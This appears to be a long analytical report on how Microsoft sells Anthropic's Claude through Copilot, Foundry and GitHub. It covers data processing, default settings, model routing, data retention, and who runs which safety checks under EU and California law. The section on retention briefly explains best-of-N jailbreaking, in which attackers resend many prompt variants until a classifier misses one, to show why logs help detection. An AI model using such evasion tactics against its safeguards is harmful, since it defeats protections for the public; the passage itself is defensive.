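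Customers who used Claude in Copilot lost several of Microsoft's usual contractual protections. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants* (2025) quoted Microsoft's warning that Claude processed data "outside all Microsoft‑managed environments and audit controls". Microsoft's Data Processing Addendum, the part of its contract that governs personal data, did not apply, and neither did its promises about where data stays, how reliably the service runs and who pays if someone sues over copyright. A company that switched Claude on in effect took on a second supplier, under Anthropic's commercial terms.

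On 7 January 2026 Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor, and Microsoft extended its own product terms, data protection addendum and copyright commitment to Claude in Copilot. Microsoft also turned Claude on by default for most commercial customers, but not for those in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). US government customers could not use Claude in Copilot because it lacked certification under FedRAMP, the government's security scheme for cloud services.

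A company must pass Microsoft's checks on security, privacy and compliance before it becomes a subprocessor, and Microsoft says it keeps monitoring suppliers afterwards. Its description of these checks doesn't mention testing how a supplier's model behaves, such as which dangerous requests it refuses. Microsoft may test for that separately, but Anthropic's subprocessor status is evidence only about how it handles data.

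Microsoft's dependence on Anthropic deepened on 9 March 2026, when it announced Copilot Cowork, which carries out long tasks such as preparing for a customer meeting by building the presentation, collecting the financial figures and emailing the team. Kahn (2026), in *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic’s AI*, reported that it runs on Claude and uses the same "agentic harness" as Anthropic's own product, Claude Cowork. A harness is the software that lets a model operate other programs and limits what it may do with them. Microsoft therefore relied on Anthropic for both the model and some of the software that restrains the agent. In Researcher, by contrast, employees could choose an OpenAI model instead of Claude.

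Claude left preview and became generally available in Foundry in June 2026. Foundry's terms have differed from Copilot's. According to a support forum reply that cited Microsoft's documentation before the June release, Anthropic ran the models on infrastructure it managed and was the data processor. Microsoft handled only sign-in, billing and the connection. A customer that bought Claude through both Copilot and Foundry could therefore have had a different company responsible for its data in each.

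On 11 November 2026 Microsoft began adding Claude Fable 5.2 to Cowork and Copilot Studio. Microsoft's *Available today* (2026) says that administrators control access and that availability may vary by region. Unlike ordinary Claude models, some of Anthropic's most advanced models, such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, require Anthropic to store customers' data, according to Microsoft documentation quoted in Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026). These models are off by default everywhere. Microsoft's customer agreement does not cover the stored data. Anthropic's terms govern it instead, roughly as they did in September 2025. Okemwa's *Microsoft blocks Claude Fable 5 for employees* (2026) reported that Microsoft barred its own employees from using Fable 5 in June because of the retention rule.

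Next, Microsoft plans to turn ordinary Claude models on by default in the UK, the EU and EFTA on 9 December 2026. Claude will then be a standard part of Copilot unless customers opt out, a little under fifteen months after it was introduced as an experiment they had to request.

### What administrators can control

Administrators manage Claude from a page in the Microsoft 365 admin centre called "AI providers operating as Microsoft subprocessors". They can allow it for all users, no users, or specific users and groups. Microsoft added the option to choose specific users and groups in late April (Microsoft, 2026). Until then, a company had to switch an outside lab on or off for its whole tenant (its own partition of Microsoft's cloud). Now a hospital, for example, can give Claude to its finance staff and withhold it from clinicians who handle patient records.

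Companies that build agents in Copilot Studio have a second switch, in the admin centre for Microsoft's Power Platform. Models that require data retention, such as Fable 5, also have their own setting, so approving Claude on the main page does not approve Fable 5.

In June 2026, Claude was the only model available in Cowork, Microsoft's most ambitious agent, and in the AI features of SharePoint, its system for storing and sharing documents. Berry, an analyst at the independent firm Directions on Microsoft, found that neither would work in a tenant that had disabled Anthropic (Berry (2026), in *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic’s Claude*). Berry nevertheless advised companies with unanswered questions about their data to disable Anthropic until they had answers.

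According to ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates* (2026), on 9 December Microsoft will enable Claude for everyone in tenants that have never chosen a setting. If administrators have already chosen to enable it for all users, no users or specific groups, Microsoft will keep that choice. Large companies employ people to read such notices, but a small firm may start sending its documents to a new supplier without anyone there having decided to.

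### How Copilot assigns a task to a model

Microsoft decides which model handles a request when it designs a feature around one lab's model. When a menu offers a choice of models, the employee can pick one, and Microsoft's routing software selects a model if the employee doesn't.

Cowork was built around Claude from the start. *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier*, Microsoft's March notice to administrators about the release in its early-access programme, Frontier, listed an enabled Anthropic setting among the requirements. By June, employees could choose between Claude and OpenAI's models in Researcher, Copilot Chat and the editing tools in Excel and PowerPoint. In Copilot Studio, the person who builds an agent chooses its model, and colleagues who use the agent inherit that choice.

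Jared Spataro, Microsoft's chief marketing officer for AI at Work, described the routing software, called Auto, at the company's November conference. Auto selects a model and a level of effort, roughly the amount of computing to use for the answer, by "balancing quality, speed, and cost" (Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*). If an analyst asks Copilot to shorten an email and then to reconcile two years of accounts, Auto might send the email to a small, cheap model and the accounts to a large one. Auto may also suggest moving a complicated job from Chat to Cowork, and the employee can accept or decline. Employees can still choose an OpenAI or Anthropic model themselves if their employer's policy permits it.

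In March, Spataro had said that Copilot "chooses the right model for the job regardless of who built it", according to Channel Insider's *Microsoft's Copilot is Becoming an AI Coworker*. The November description is more informative because it includes cost. Microsoft sold Copilot for a fixed $30 per user per month in March. Under a fixed price, each expensive answer reduces Microsoft's profit, so it has a reason to pick a cheaper model than the employee would have picked. Berry expected Microsoft to move towards charging by use, and by December ChangePilot listed Cowork, Code and Autopilot among the features with usage-based billing. For those features, the customer has more reason to worry that Auto will choose a model that costs too much.

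One request can also pass through two labs' models. Microsoft explains in its account of subprocessors that Researcher can draft a report with one model and have another revise it for completeness and structure. Berry reports that Critique, the mode that combines Claude with OpenAI's models, was Researcher's default. The second model may catch the first one's mistakes, but the report then depends on both labs. A failure at either could interrupt it unless Microsoft has arranged for Researcher to continue with only the other lab's model.

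Microsoft says that Copilot displays an indicator when Claude is in use, but Berry found that the model behind some features was not always clear. If an answer is wrong or a refusal makes no sense, the employee may not know whether the problem came from Anthropic's model, OpenAI's model or Microsoft's own software.

### Where Claude processes European and British data

Until December 2026, using Claude in Copilot generally meant sending data out of Microsoft's cloud. Berry found that OpenAI's models ran in Azure, while prompts for Claude went to Anthropic's servers in the data centres of Amazon or Google, Microsoft's two largest cloud competitors. These servers were mainly in the United States. Spataro had told Kahn that Cowork runs in the cloud within the customer's own tenant. The two accounts are compatible if Cowork's software and files stay in the tenant and only the text that Claude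 needs leaves it.

This mattered most in Europe because Claude was outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's contractual commitment to store and process customers' data within the EU and EFTA. The commitment goes beyond what European law requires. On 5 November Charles Lamanna, the executive vice president in charge of Copilot, announced that Claude's processing would move inside the boundary by the end of 2026 (Lamanna (2026), in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*).

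Britain is outside the boundary. British customers will have Claude on by default from the same day as European ones, but Anthropic processes their data in the US, according to *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (Constantin, 2026), which follows reporting by The Register. ChangePilot says Microsoft has announced no commitment to process the data in the UK, and advises customers to check Microsoft's current list of subprocessors.

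| Customer's location | Main Claude setting until 9 December | From 9 December | Where Claude processes the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and EFTA | Off by default | On, unless an administrator has chosen otherwise | Moving into the EU Data Boundary in December |
| UK | Off by default | On, unless an administrator has chosen otherwise | United States, according to press reports; no UK commitment |
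| Most other commercial customers | On since January 2026 | On | Mainly the United States |
| US government and sovereign clouds | Not available | No change announced | – |

Press reports differ partly because Microsoft changed its plan within days. Lamanna wrote that Claude was off by default in the EU and EFTA and that administrators could turn it on. Soon afterwards, Microsoft notified administrators of the 9 December switch. On 11 November, before the move had happened, Constantin correctly described Microsoft's documentation as placing Claude outside the EU boundary. ChangePilot treats the British and European changes as separate notices, but its heading, "UK and EU Data Boundary", could lead a hurried reader to think that Britain is inside the EU boundary.

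An older, separate setting, which Microsoft created in spring 2026 for European and British customers, allowed Claude only in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. It was on by default for tenants created after 25 March. For some older tenants, it also came on by default, with processing outside the EU boundary from 4 May, according to a copy of Microsoft's notice in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*. A company could therefore have Claude off in the main setting but on in Excel. In a notice of 30 April, however, Microsoft described Claude for editing Word documents as off by default in the same countries.

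On 9 December Microsoft will retire the apps-only option and move tenants that use it to "All users". If an administrator chose to limit Claude to a few Office programs, it will become available throughout Copilot and in Copilot Studio unless they select a narrower setting first. ChangePilot's assurance that Microsoft will respect existing choices is not true for these customers.

The timing is also slightly uncertain for European customers. Topedia Blog says that processing will move into the boundary "starting in December" and that Claude will be on by default from 9 December, but Lamanna promised the move only by the end of the year. If Microsoft enables Claude for a tenant before the new processing is ready, some of the tenant's data could leave the boundary for days or weeks. A cautious administrator could avoid this by choosing "No users" now and turning Claude on once Microsoft confirms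 the move.

Processing in Europe answers a question about data protection but leaves Anthropic in control of the model.

### Why Microsoft pays a competitor

Microsoft says it added Claude to give customers choice. "Every 60 days at least, there's a new king of the hill," Spataro told Kahn, arguing that customers want a platform that spares them from switching suppliers each time. The argument suits Microsoft, which owns the platform. Berry notes that using several labs reduces dependence on any one of them but moves the lock-in to Microsoft. A company can change the model behind Copilot from a menu, but to leave Copilot it would have to rebuild its agents and retrain its staff.

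Press accounts add a less flattering reason, describing complaints in 2025 about Copilot's work in Excel and PowerPoint and a proposal from Lamanna to pay Anthropic for its models. Microsoft's product pages do not mention the complaints, but the rollout order is consistent with them, since European customers got Claude by default in Excel and PowerPoint first, with Word to follow in the summer. Berry also lists complicated Excel work among the tasks at which users thought Claude was stronger. *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025), from Office 365 for IT Pros, says both labs' models could insert glaring mistakes into text but Claude seemed to do better. That is one person's impression, and a controlled comparison on real office files would be much better evidence. By June, Berry thought the differences between models were narrowing, which would make quality a weaker reason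 for keeping two suppliers.

A second supplier also improves Microsoft's bargaining position with OpenAI, since a buyer that can credibly go elsewhere usually gets a better deal. ITPro's *Satya Nadella says “our multi-model approach goes beyond choice”* described the September 2025 announcement as a further move away from exclusivity with OpenAI, and Berry lists reducing dependence as one of Microsoft's aims. The announcement came about a month before Microsoft and OpenAI agreed their October 2025 terms, but the timing alone cannot show that Claude affected the negotiations. Microsoft had another reason to move quickly, because OpenAI was beginning to sell to Microsoft's customers.

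Microsoft has a financial reason to favour Anthropic's growth. Press reports, citing the technology news site The Information, put Microsoft's spending on Anthropic's models at roughly $500 million a year. Anthropic's minimum payments for Azure average about $6.7 billion a year between November 2026 and June 2033, more than thirteen times as much. If the press figure is even roughly right, Microsoft sells far more to Anthropic than it buys. Azure's sales staff can also offer Claude to developers through Foundry.

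Microsoft's own models are a hedge against both labs, though there is little public evidence of their use in Copilot. Lamanna mentions "Microsoft-operated models" that already process data inside the EU boundary, but that phrase could include OpenAI models that Microsoft runs in Azure. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers, is a clearer example because it has offered a Microsoft model called MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. GitHub will retire that model on 18 December, the last of ten models it is retiring over about a month, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements*. Replacements are turned on automatically unless an administrator has disabled that setting. Microsoft can evidently put its own models into a product that customers use, but offering a coding model is very little evidence about whether one could take over a long Cowork task from Claude.

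### Why Anthropic sells through Microsoft

Copilot makes Claude available to people who already work in Microsoft's software. In March 2026 Microsoft told Kahn that 90 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, used Copilot, and that paid seats had grown by more than 160 per cent in a year. Anthropic would need years to sign contracts with all those companies and pass their security reviews. As a subprocessor, it can serve them under their existing contracts with Microsoft.

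Microsoft also holds the material that office work requires. Spataro puts the contents of Microsoft 365 at more than 19.5 exabytes, or 19.5 billion gigabytes, and Copilot searches a customer's share of it for what a task needs. In March, Anthropic's Claude Cowork ran on the user's computer, and Spataro told Kahn that it lacked access to a company's data in the cloud. Spataro was describing a rival's product and had an incentive to stress its limits. Still, a model that can read the relevant emails and meeting notes will usually give a more useful answer than the same model without them.

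Anthropic gets this reach by giving up its direct relationship with the customer. Microsoft owns the contract, sets the defaults and writes the routing software. If Auto began sending most work to OpenAI, Anthropic's income from Copilot would fall without any customer choosing to leave. The direct loss would be bearable, because Microsoft's purchases, reported at $500 million a year, amount to about 1.5 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at the pace of the first half of 2026.

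Anthropic has also kept building products that compete with Copilot. Kahn reported that Microsoft's shares fell by more than 14 per cent between the launch of Claude Cowork in mid-January 2026 and early March, as investors worried that agents would replace conventional business software. Other news also moved the shares in those weeks, so Claude Cowork may not explain the whole fall. In November, Anthropic launched Claude Sheets and other office tools in the same week that Microsoft's plan to enable Claude in Britain became public.

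Microsoft's internal figures suggested that month that the threat was smaller than investors feared. The Information's *Microsoft Data Shows Claude Is Stalling Against Copilot in Office* reported that use of Anthropic's own features in Office apps, which let people sort email or do other work with Claude without going through Copilot, was stalling against Copilot. Microsoft has an interest in reassuring its shareholders, and the figures cover an early stage of the competition. They also leave out Claude's work inside Copilot. If an employee stops using Anthropic's add-in and asks Copilot instead, the figures count this as Copilot use even when Claude writes the answer. In that case, Anthropic would lose a direct customer but keep some of the revenue.

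### Amazon and Salesforce

In July 2025, Amazon launched Kiro, a coding tool built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models. Unlike Microsoft, Amazon could run Claude in its own cloud, so it did not have to send customers' prompts to a competitor's data centre.

Salesforce sells software for managing customers and does not run a hyperscale cloud. In October 2025 it announced that Claude, supplied through Amazon Bedrock, would be a preferred model for its Agentforce agents in regulated industries such as finance and health care. It promised to keep Claude's traffic inside Salesforce's private section of the cloud, an assurance about data location that Copilot's customers lacked at the time. Using Claude through Bedrock made the product depend on Anthropic for the model and Amazon for the machines. If a lab raises its prices or retires a model, Salesforce has less to bargain with than Microsoft,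 which has data centres, an investment in Anthropic and a large OpenAI licence. Salesforce can still switch to other labs' models, as Microsoft can.

### What Microsoft does not publish

Microsoft's announcements and support pages describe where Claude is available but include little about how often Copilot uses it, and they do not give each lab's share of requests. That share would show how much of Copilot would stop, slow down or change if one lab became unavailable. The reported $500 million is not a measure of this share, because the price of a request varies enormously with the model and the length of the task. A few thousand Cowork jobs could cost more than a million short questions in Chat.

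Spataro names the three things Auto balances but doesn't say how much weight each carries, so an administrator cannot predict which tasks will go to Claude, or tell whether a change in answer quality came from a new model or a new routing rule. This makes testing difficult, because a bank might approve Copilot after checking a thousand sample questions in November, and Auto could route the same questions differently in December.

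Microsoft also depends on Anthropic for capacity. Its notice about Excel and PowerPoint, in itelio's copy, made the European default conditional on "available capacity from Anthropic". The notice does not explain what happens if capacity runs short once a customer relies on the feature. Microsoft could queue the requests, send them to an OpenAI model or turn the feature off.

The best public evidence of what would fail without Claude comes from what happens when an administrator turns Anthropic's models off. In June, a tenant without those models kept Copilot Chat, which could run on OpenAI's models, but lost Cowork and the AI features in SharePoint. A sudden withdrawal by Anthropic would probably have had the same effect on every tenant at once, at least until Microsoft replaced Claude with another model. For Cowork, Microsoft would also have to check that a harness designed for Claude still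 restrained the new model.

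## Who runs the safety checks when one company sells another's model

The harness around Cowork is one of several protections in a product built on Claude, and different companies run them. A bank that buys Copilot relies on Anthropic to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, on Microsoft to limit which files the assistant can open, and on its own administrators to choose sensible settings. If each assumes that another is checking for a particular problem, nobody may check for it.

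### The layers of protection

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain requests, and the model keeps that tendency wherever it is sold. Anthropic also writes rules for using the model, tests it for harmful answers and enforces the rules as requests arrive, largely with safety classifiers.

A cloud company may add its own content filters. According to Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, Google checks for images of child sexual abuse in requests to every Anthropic model it hosts. This check is separate from the filters Anthropic supplies.

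The integrator's software controls what the model can read, which commands it can run and what goes into the logs. These permissions still protect the customer when the model behaves badly, because an agent can't leak a payroll database it has no access to. The customer can narrow the permissions further. GitHub (2026) announced in September that its Copilot app and command-line tool now apply content exclusions, which companies use to keep sensitive code away from the model.

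The table shows who is responsible for each layer when a customer uses Claude through four products.

| Layer | GitHub Copilot | Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Lab's safety classifiers | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's classifiers, on a service Amazon operates |
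| Content filters | GitHub | Probably none unless the customer adds one | Microsoft | Optional guardrails that the customer sets up |
| Permissions and logs | GitHub | The customer's developers | Microsoft, with Anthropic's harness in Cowork | The customer's developers |
| Customer's main settings | Which models to allow; content exclusions | Hosting option; filters | Anthropic switch; separate setting for Fable | Data retention; guardrails |
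| Data processor for prompts | GitHub, but Anthropic retains Fable data | Anthropic | Microsoft, with Anthropic as subprocessor; Anthropic for Fable | Amazon |

Customers of Foundry and Bedrock buy access to a model rather than a finished assistant. A company that builds a product on either one becomes an integrator and has to supply the permissions and logs that GitHub and Microsoft supply in their Copilots.

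### Does Foundry filter Claude by default?

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether Foundry filters content for Claude by default. In a December 2025 guide to Claude, Microsoft warned that Foundry "doesn't provide built-in content filtering for Claude models at deployment time" and told customers to set it up themselves. But on a general page about Foundry's older portal, Microsoft says that every model except audio models is protected by default. Elsewhere, Microsoft limits the filtering system to models "sold directly by Azure", which excludes Claude because Microsoft classes it as a "Non-Microsoft Product".

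Foundry probably does not filter Claude by default. The guide written specifically for Claude deserves the most weight, and the description of models sold directly by Azure supports it. A customer who doesn't want to rely on this reading can set up a filter and send it some test prompts.

Microsoft filters OpenAI's models on Azure by default and monitors them for abuse. Because of this difference, a developer who replaces an OpenAI model with Claude might lose Microsoft's filter without noticing, since the sign-in and the Azure bill would stay the same. Anthropic's classifiers would not fully replace that filter. The additional safeguards on Fable mainly cover cyberattacks and biology, while Microsoft's default filters screen for hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm and attempts to override the model's instructions.

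Developers also have to handle refusals. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5 in Foundry, the software receives a technically successful response that contains a refusal marker instead of an answer. A program that checks only for errors could show the user a blank reply. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Foundry does not support Anthropic's automatic switch to a fallback model. Developers must therefore write that step themselves and decide which model, if any, should receive the refused prompt.

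### What abuse data reaches Anthropic

Anthropic operates Claude in Foundry, whether it runs on Azure's infrastructure or Anthropic's. When Azure hosts the model, any prompts and answers that Anthropic retains stay on Azure, including those its safety systems have flagged for review. Classifier scores, identifiers, and usage and billing data go to Anthropic's systems. Azure hosts only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, so requests to Fable go to Anthropic's infrastructure.

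InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported in July that flagged content could leave Azure for review by Anthropic's trust and safety team. According to Anthropic's current guide, the content is stored on Azure, but the team can still review it. For a customer worried about who reads its documents, the review matters more than where the content is stored.

Microsoft gives Anthropic the customer's contact details and usage volume, so Anthropic can identify the company behind a suspicious account. Anthropic may not know which employee or end user typed a particular prompt.

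Amazon is the data processor for Claude on Bedrock, but Amazon and Anthropic have described the handling of Fable data differently. An Amazon launch announcement, quoted by TomAnthony in *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*, warned customers that once they accepted retention, their data would "leave AWS’s data and security boundary". Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* tells Bedrock customers that retained data "stays in AWS". The Context's *Mythos Has a Hidden Price* (2026) pointed out the inconsistency in June. Both statements could be true if Amazon stores the records and Anthropic's systems can read them. A bank whose regulator asks where its data is needs a clearer answer, preferably in its contract.

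According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep prompts and answers for up to two years if its automated systems flag them, even when the customer has a zero data retention agreement. A law firm with such an agreement still needs to ask what triggers a flag.

### Fable 5 in GitHub Copilot

In June 2026 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, added Anthropic's Fable 5 to its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot (GitHub, 2026). The other Claude models in Copilot ran under zero data retention, but Anthropic kept Fable 5 prompts and answers for up to 30 days so that its classifiers could detect harmful or abusive use. Anthropic promised not to train on them.

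GitHub left Fable 5 off for business customers until an administrator enabled it, and treated enabling it as acknowledgement of the retention rule. If a programmer at an insurance company then asked Fable 5 to find a fault in the claims software, Copilot might collect several files, including test data with real customers' names. Anthropic could hold all of it for 30 days. The administrator would have accepted this on behalf of every programmer in the company and the customers named in the test data.

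Copilot's other protections still applied. GitHub controlled what its software collected, and the insurer could have excluded the test data. But the retention rule made a mistake at that stage more serious, because a file sent by accident would stay in Anthropic's records after the programmer closed the window.

Microsoft was more cautious about how customers should use the model in Microsoft 365 Copilot. itelio's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 available in Copilot Cowork (Frontier)* reproduces a notice in which Microsoft described Fable 5 as "intended for evaluation and experimentation, not production use". Users saw a message that the model's provider would retain their prompts and responses.

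Microsoft was even more cautious with its own employees. On 10 June The Verge reported that Fable 5 was missing from the models listed in the versions of GitHub Copilot that Microsoft's staff use. Yellow's *What Made Microsoft Restrict Claude Fable 5 For Its Own Employees?* summarises the report, saying that Microsoft's lawyers were reviewing Anthropic's terms because of concerns about customer data and confidential information, and that employees could still use Claude models with zero data retention. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* cites Reuters, which cited The Verge, so the many articles about the restriction largely rely on a single report.

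Two days later, an export order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone, which made the restriction irrelevant for the time being. But Microsoft had been selling a model on terms that its own lawyers had not yet cleared for internal use. This may have been consistent, because Microsoft's employees work with other companies' data and Microsoft has made promises about how it is handled. However, many GitHub customers have made similar promises to their own clients, and few have as many lawyers to review a new model's terms in its first week.

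### Why Anthropic wanted the records

Some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. If a classifier checks each version separately and nothing is stored, there is no record of the 299 failed attempts when the 300th succeeds. A log of all 300 prompts would make the attack obvious. An espionage campaign can be harder to detect because its operators may spread innocent-looking tasks over several accounts.

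Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives another reason for retention. Some misuse involved login details stolen from legitimate businesses. A thief using a bank's account looks like the bank until someone compares the new activity with the old, so in such cases retention protects the customer as well as the public.

Customers in regulated industries objected for practical reasons. A company that lets a new supplier hold its data may have to tell its own customers and amend their contracts. Rules may also limit who can see privileged legal papers or reports on drug safety. Anthropic replied that its staff could not read retained conversations by default, that only a small group of approved reviewers could see flagged ones, and that a tamper-proof log recorded each access. These measures make casual snooping much less likely, but they do not help a lawyer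 who is not allowed to disclose a document to any outside reviewer.

Retention also burdens different people from those it protects. If Claude helps someone break into a hospital, the hospital suffers, even if it has never bought anything from Anthropic. The businesses that buy Claude are the ones whose records are kept, so they will tend to prefer less monitoring than would be best for everyone, and a lab that listens only to its customers may provide too little. But a store of confidential prompts from thousands of companies would be very attractive to thieves, so there is good reason to keep only what detection requires.

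### How the dispute ended

Anthropic offered a compromise on 1 September 2026, when it released Fable 5.1. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer can store the records in its own cloud account with its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of activity and send any warnings directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. No Anthropic employee has to review them. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers on the design, including the largest American banks. Wells Fargo said it would keep custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection".

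Anthropic does not charge for the system, but a customer that stores the records pays its cloud company for storage and data transfer. OpenAI had announced a comparable system, Private Safety Processing, the month before, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). Willing concluded that business customers were beginning to influence how labs design their safety systems. Events support that view, since Anthropic changed its terms within three months and cited customers' difficulties as the reason.

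The headline overstates the change. As The Stack noted, customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. The 30-day rule remains the default for everyone else.

The new system also shifts responsibility. Under the June rules, a trained reviewer at Anthropic could examine a suspicious pattern, but now the warning may go only to the customer. A large bank has a security team that reads such warnings all day, but at a small software company a warning could sit unread for a week. If the person misusing Claude is also the administrator who receives the warnings, nobody else may see them. Anthropic describes the system as state-of-the-art at detecting misuse, but its announcement includes no detection rates for comparing the old and new arrangements.

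Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models that need additional safeguards and gives the current terms for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic added to the list on 9 November 2026. By default, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days on every platform that offers the model, and longer if a safety investigation or the law requires it. Eligible organisations can use the model with zero retention in their own internal business applications while they move to the new safeguards. Anthropic's usage policy and real-time classifiers still apply to these organisations, and Anthropic can change or withdraw the arrangement, for example in response to misuse.

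GitHub (2026) announced in September that eligible businesses could use Fable 5 and 5.1 in Copilot with zero retention until the end of the year, after which continued use would require the new safeguards. Fable 5.2 has since become generally available in Copilot. Anthropic's terms let products built on Claude offer zero retention for Fable 5.2 too, but only by agreement with Anthropic. An administrator who obtained the exemption in September should ask GitHub whether it covers Fable 5.2 before enabling the model.

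### Rules passed on by contract

Anthropic has no direct contract with most people who use Claude through another company's product. It relies on each seller to pass on its usage policy, which forbids uses such as developing weapons or malicious software. For some sensitive work, including medical and legal advice to the public, the policy also requires a qualified person to review the answer and the business to disclose that it used AI.

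A company that buys Claude in Foundry accepts Anthropic's terms when it makes the purchase. Microsoft tells the company to make sure its applications comply with the policy, and the company must then set rules for its own users. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the customer's contract with Microsoft covers most Claude models instead, so Microsoft is responsible to Anthropic for how the product works.

Each contract passes on a rule but not the means of checking that it is followed. If a clinic's chatbot gives medical advice, Anthropic may be able to see the prompt and the answer, but not whether a doctor read the answer before the patient did. The clinic can check this, but it may never have read a policy written by its supplier's supplier. Anthropic's main sanction is to cut off an account, and if the account belongs to an integrator, that also affects thousands of innocent customers.

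### What the law requires of each company

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for companies that provide general-purpose models and for those that build systems on them. The rules for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

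Under Article 53, Anthropic must give companies that build on Claude its acceptable use policies and enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this category, and Claude's most capable versions almost certainly qualify. Anthropic must evaluate such models, including by attacking them as a hostile user would. It must also reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

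Microsoft does not take over these duties for Claude just by putting it in Copilot. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original training, and few integrators come near that threshold. As the provider of the Copilot system, Microsoft does have duties of its own, such as making sure people know they are dealing with an AI.

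The Act is stricter about high-risk uses, such as choosing between job applicants. For these, Article 25 requires a written agreement committing component suppliers to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. This would make it much clearer who checks what. But the EU moved to postpone the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and they mostly wouldn't cover an ordinary office assistant anyway.

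California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, puts its duties almost entirely on labs. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and it must notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of each incident's discovery. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

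These duties stay with Anthropic when another company sells Claude. An integrator has none under SB 53 unless it trains a frontier model itself. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and most failures of a workplace product are far smaller.

### A harmful answer that nobody recorded

Suppose a pharmacy chain builds an advice service on an older Claude model in Foundry. It has a zero-retention agreement because the questions concern people's health, and it leaves the other settings unchanged. The service tells a customer that two medicines are safe to take together when they are not, and the customer ends up in hospital.

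Microsoft provided the connection but probably no filter. Anthropic provided the model, but a classifier for dangerous misuse isn't meant to stop an ordinary question about tablets. The pharmacy may have assumed that one of the two much larger companies was checking medical answers. Unless a safety system flagged the exchange, Anthropic has no copy of it, and Microsoft's role did not require it to keep one. If the pharmacy kept no log either, nobody can establish whether the model made a mistake, the pharmacy's instructions were misleading, or the customer left out something important.

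Customers have had trouble finding out in advance what records would be kept. Meyer (2026), in *Clarification Need*, asked Microsoft in April what Anthropic kept when a customer used Claude through Foundry. A Microsoft moderator replied that no single document fully described retention, and that agreements between the two companies might contain non-public terms. Anthropic's current guide answers much of Meyer's question, but customers must still combine the two companies' terms, and the agreement between the companies remains private.

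The published contracts deal with the gap mainly by making the pharmacy responsible. Microsoft's terms refer customers to Anthropic for accountability for the model and its answers. Anthropic's commercial terms make customers responsible for judging whether an answer suits their purpose, and limit most claims to roughly what the customer paid in the previous year. Microsoft names Anthropic as the provider of the service-level agreement for Claude in Foundry, but such agreements normally cover whether a service is available, not whether its answers are correct. The usage policy comes closest to preventing the accident, because it would have required a pharmacist or another qualified person to review the advice.

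European law will give the injured customer a more direct way to seek compensation. By 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products placed on the market after that date. An injured person can claim against the maker of a defective product and, in some cases, the maker of a defective component. A contract between the companies cannot remove that right. A court would still have to decide whether the model was defective or the pharmacy had misused it, and would need records to do so.

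Anthropic recommends that Foundry customers keep their own logs for at least 30 days. If the pharmacy kept a log that only staff already allowed to see patients' questions could read, it would preserve the evidence without sending it to another company. The contract could also specify who filters the answers, who receives safety warnings and how quickly each company must tell the others about a failure. A small customer is unlikely to get Microsoft or Anthropic to negotiate such terms, but it can answer the same questions for itself before the service opens.

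## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and what Microsoft kept selling

Companies that sell Claude contractually require their customers to follow Anthropic's usage policy. In early 2026, two clauses of that policy led to a break between Anthropic and the US military. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow two uses. The penalties the government first announced would have forced Microsoft, Amazon and Google to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

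### Two uses Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts that neither side disputes. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines select and kill people without a human decision.

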